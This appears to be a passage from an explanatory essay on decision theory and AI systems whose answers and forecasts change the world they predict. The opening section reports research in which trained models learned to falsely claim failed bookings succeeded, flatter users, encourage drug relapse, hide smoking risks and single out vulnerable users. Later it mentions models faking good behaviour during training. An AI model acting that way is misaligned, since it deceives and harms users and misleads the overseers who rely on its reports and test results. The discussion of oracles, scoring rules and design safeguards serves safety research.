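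The model had already had safety training and at first rarely did anything harmful, except in some conversations where users wanted advice. Within a few rounds, it learned to respond to booking errors that the user couldn't see by claiming that the booking had succeeded or suggesting that the trip was a bad idea anyway. It also learned to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs and to agree with extreme political views. Other users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, and the model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would try it.

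The smoking case is the only one in which the agent clearly changes the state to raise its score. The conversations about drugs lasted a single reply, so the model couldn't change what the user was like before the rating came. It learned to recognise what each user already wanted to hear, which is closer to Savage's cook inspecting an egg. When Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A system whose score rewards the wrong thing can therefore do harm without influencing the state.

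The safeguards helped only partly. Adding standard safety data had little effect on the harmful replies, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. It improved the model's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings but became better at talking users out of their trips.

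The researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour, so the study can't measure how common such users are. It does show that training can find them if they exist, with a simple method and a model far weaker than those of 2026. Models from another family, Gemma-2, behaved similarly.

In all of these experiments, the learners discovered the benefits of influence by trial and error. A model that knew it was in training might work them out by reasoning. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioural tests, and is concerned that future models might fake good behaviour during training. Such a model's future behaviour is a state that its present answer may affect. A developer who treats the answer only as evidence of what the model is like may be making the same mistake as the observer who read the jockey's prices as probabilities.

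### Systems that would only estimate

If the danger comes from AI systems that act, one could build systems that only work out what is true. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own in the world. Richens and colleagues class this as a proposal for a passive oracle, which is essentially a world model.

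The theorems imply a limit to the proposal. Richens and colleagues note that anyone with an accurate model of the world can use it to find good policies for any well-defined objective, without collecting more data. A company with an excellent oracle could turn it into an agent by adding only a planning program. The proposal therefore depends on people choosing not to add one, or on using the oracle to check the plans of other systems.

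The main objection, however, is that a system's answers also affect the world. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys more books after learning that a model predicts students' success from the number of books at home. Suppose that a bank has a 0.4 chance of failing if the system publishes a forecast of 0, and that this chance rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point in the forecast. A forecast of 0.8 is accurate, because it makes the chance of failure 0.8, and its expected squared error is 0.16. A forecast of 1 raises the chance of failure to 0.9, but its expected squared error is only 0.10. A system that minimised squared error would therefore publish the forecast of 1, which is wrong and makes failure more likely.

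Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters who can't influence the event do best by reporting their real probability. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that when forecasts do influence the event, the reports with the best expected score are generally inaccurate. For yes-or-no questions they also found a remedy, provided that the influence is limited. Some proper scoring rules bring the best report as close as one likes to an accurate one. One such rule, where p is the forecast, pays

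e^(kp) × (1 + k(1 − p)) if the bank fails, and e^(kp) × (1 − kp) if it survives.

The best forecast for this bank is then 0.8 + 1/k. With k = 10, the system forecasts 0.90 and the bank fails with probability 0.85. With k = 100, the system forecasts 0.81 and the probability is 0.805. But at k = 100, if the bank fails, a forecast of 1 earns a score more than 10⁴⁰ times as large as a forecast of 0, and it is hard to see how anyone could train a system on scores that vary this much. For questions with three or more possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no scoring rule offers the same guarantee.

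It may be more practical to train the system to fit its forecasts to observed outcomes without rewarding it for influencing them. If this process converges, it produces a stable forecast, which is accurate in this setting. However, Krueger's experiments show that a second layer of selection can bring back the incentive to influence outcomes.

### Choosing among accurate forecasts

Accuracy alone may not determine which forecast to publish. Suppose a second bank fails with probability 0.05 if the forecast is 0.2 or lower and 0.95 if it is 0.8 or higher, with the probability rising linearly in between. Forecasts of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 are all accurate once published. The first and last have the same expected squared error, 0.0475, so a system that only minimises this error has no reason to choose one over the other, although the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after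 the last.

Abram Demski's *FixDT*, short for fixed-point decision theory, is an attempt to say what a rational agent should do here. It represents a belief as a map from the probabilities the agent might adopt to the probabilities that would then be correct. Savage's agent is the special case in which the map always gives the same answer, because the agent's beliefs do not affect the world. In general, the agent must adopt probabilities that the map leaves unchanged, and should choose those with the highest expected utility. For the second bank, that means 0.05. The map must be continuous to guarantee that such probabilities exist. For example, if a bank failed whenever the forecast was below one half and survived otherwise, no forecast could be accurate.

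The theory does not even need a separate category of actions. Suppose that a robot's motor runs whenever the robot thinks it more likely than not that the motor will run. The robot would then be right if it were certain that the motor will run, and also right if it were certain that it won't, so it starts the motor by becoming certain that it will run. Levi held that agents cannot predict their own choices while deliberating about them, but this robot deliberates by choosing a prediction.

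The agent would have difficulty learning the map. Suppose the system has been publishing 0.95 for the second bank, and suspects that the true chance of failure is always halfway between its forecast and 0.95. This is wrong, and it implies that the forecast of 0.05, which would save the bank, would be inaccurate. But it gives the correct chance of failure when the forecast is 0.95, so no number of failed banks would be evidence against it. The operator who didn't know how strongly her machine responded could find out by disturbing it. To do the same, this system would have to publish a forecast that it believed to be inaccurate, which the theory forbids.

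Demski thinks an agent can probably learn some accurate forecasts but not others. If the system publishes 0.55 for the second bank, the chance of failure is 0.575, so correcting the forecast moves it further from 0.5 and eventually to 0.95. Near 0.05 and 0.95, corrections lead back to the accurate forecast. The forecasts that are easy to learn this way can be the harmful ones. In one of Demski's examples, a news network reports honestly on bank runs, and about 5% more runs happen each week than it forecast, so it keeps raising its forecasts, which causes more runs. Cutting the published numbers by 10% might help until viewers notice and add the 10% back. Demski presents this as grounds for pessimism, not as proof that such learning is impossible.

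Supporters of passive systems have some good replies. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested in 2017 that an oracle should receive a score only on randomly selected occasions when nobody sees its answer, so that it gains nothing from influencing anyone. For the first bank, it would learn to forecast what happens when nobody sees a forecast. That forecast may become wrong as soon as someone reads it, but the error wouldn't come from an attempt to steer the reader. Alternatively, the system could report the whole map, including what would follow from publishing 0.05 or 0.95, and leave a person to choose which number to publish. This seems right for the second bank, since whoever picks the number decides whether the bank survives, and an accountable official is better placed to make that decision than a scoring rule. But it works only if the system can estimate the map, and the official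 may depend on the system's account of it.

The objection is also weak for many scientific questions. Whether a molecule binds to a given protein doesn't depend on what anyone publishes about it. The case for passive systems is strongest for such questions and weakest for banks, elections and wars, where people may most want forecasts.

### What a designer may treat as fixed

A designer who applies decision theory to an AI agent can safely treat the past as fixed, including whatever is already in a company's accounts. The designer can also treat as fixed the way the world responds to a given action, such as a door opening on three pushes in ten. The agent may be very uncertain about these things, and it can use Savage's theory to decide how to act under that uncertainty. A user's preferences also count as fixed within a single exchange, but not over a year of conversations.

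Other things stay fixed only if something prevents the agent from changing them, such as the record of its own performance, the later opinions of its raters, the data that will train its successor and the events it publishes forecasts about. A designer can remove the agent's power over some of these, for example by keeping test results on a computer that it can't write to. Withholding information also helps. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge it, so it can't tailor its tricks to each of them as it can with users.

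If a system can still change the state, its designer can only try to ensure that nothing rewards it for doing so, which is weaker protection than removing that power. Krueger and colleagues note that an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident. They often consider giving the agent no such incentive better than rewarding it for keeping preferences as they are, since people also change their minds for good reasons. An incentive can also come from outside the program. If engineers try several versions of a recommender every month and keep the one with the most satisfied users, they are doing by hand what population-based training did automatically, and they may select the version that has changed its users most.

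When the system that only answers questions about a company's accounts is asked about last year, it faces a fixed state, as Savage's cook does, provided it can read the books but not edit them. If managers ask it which divisions will lose money next year and then cut the budgets of the ones it names, its forecasts affect the accounts that will later be used to judge those forecasts.
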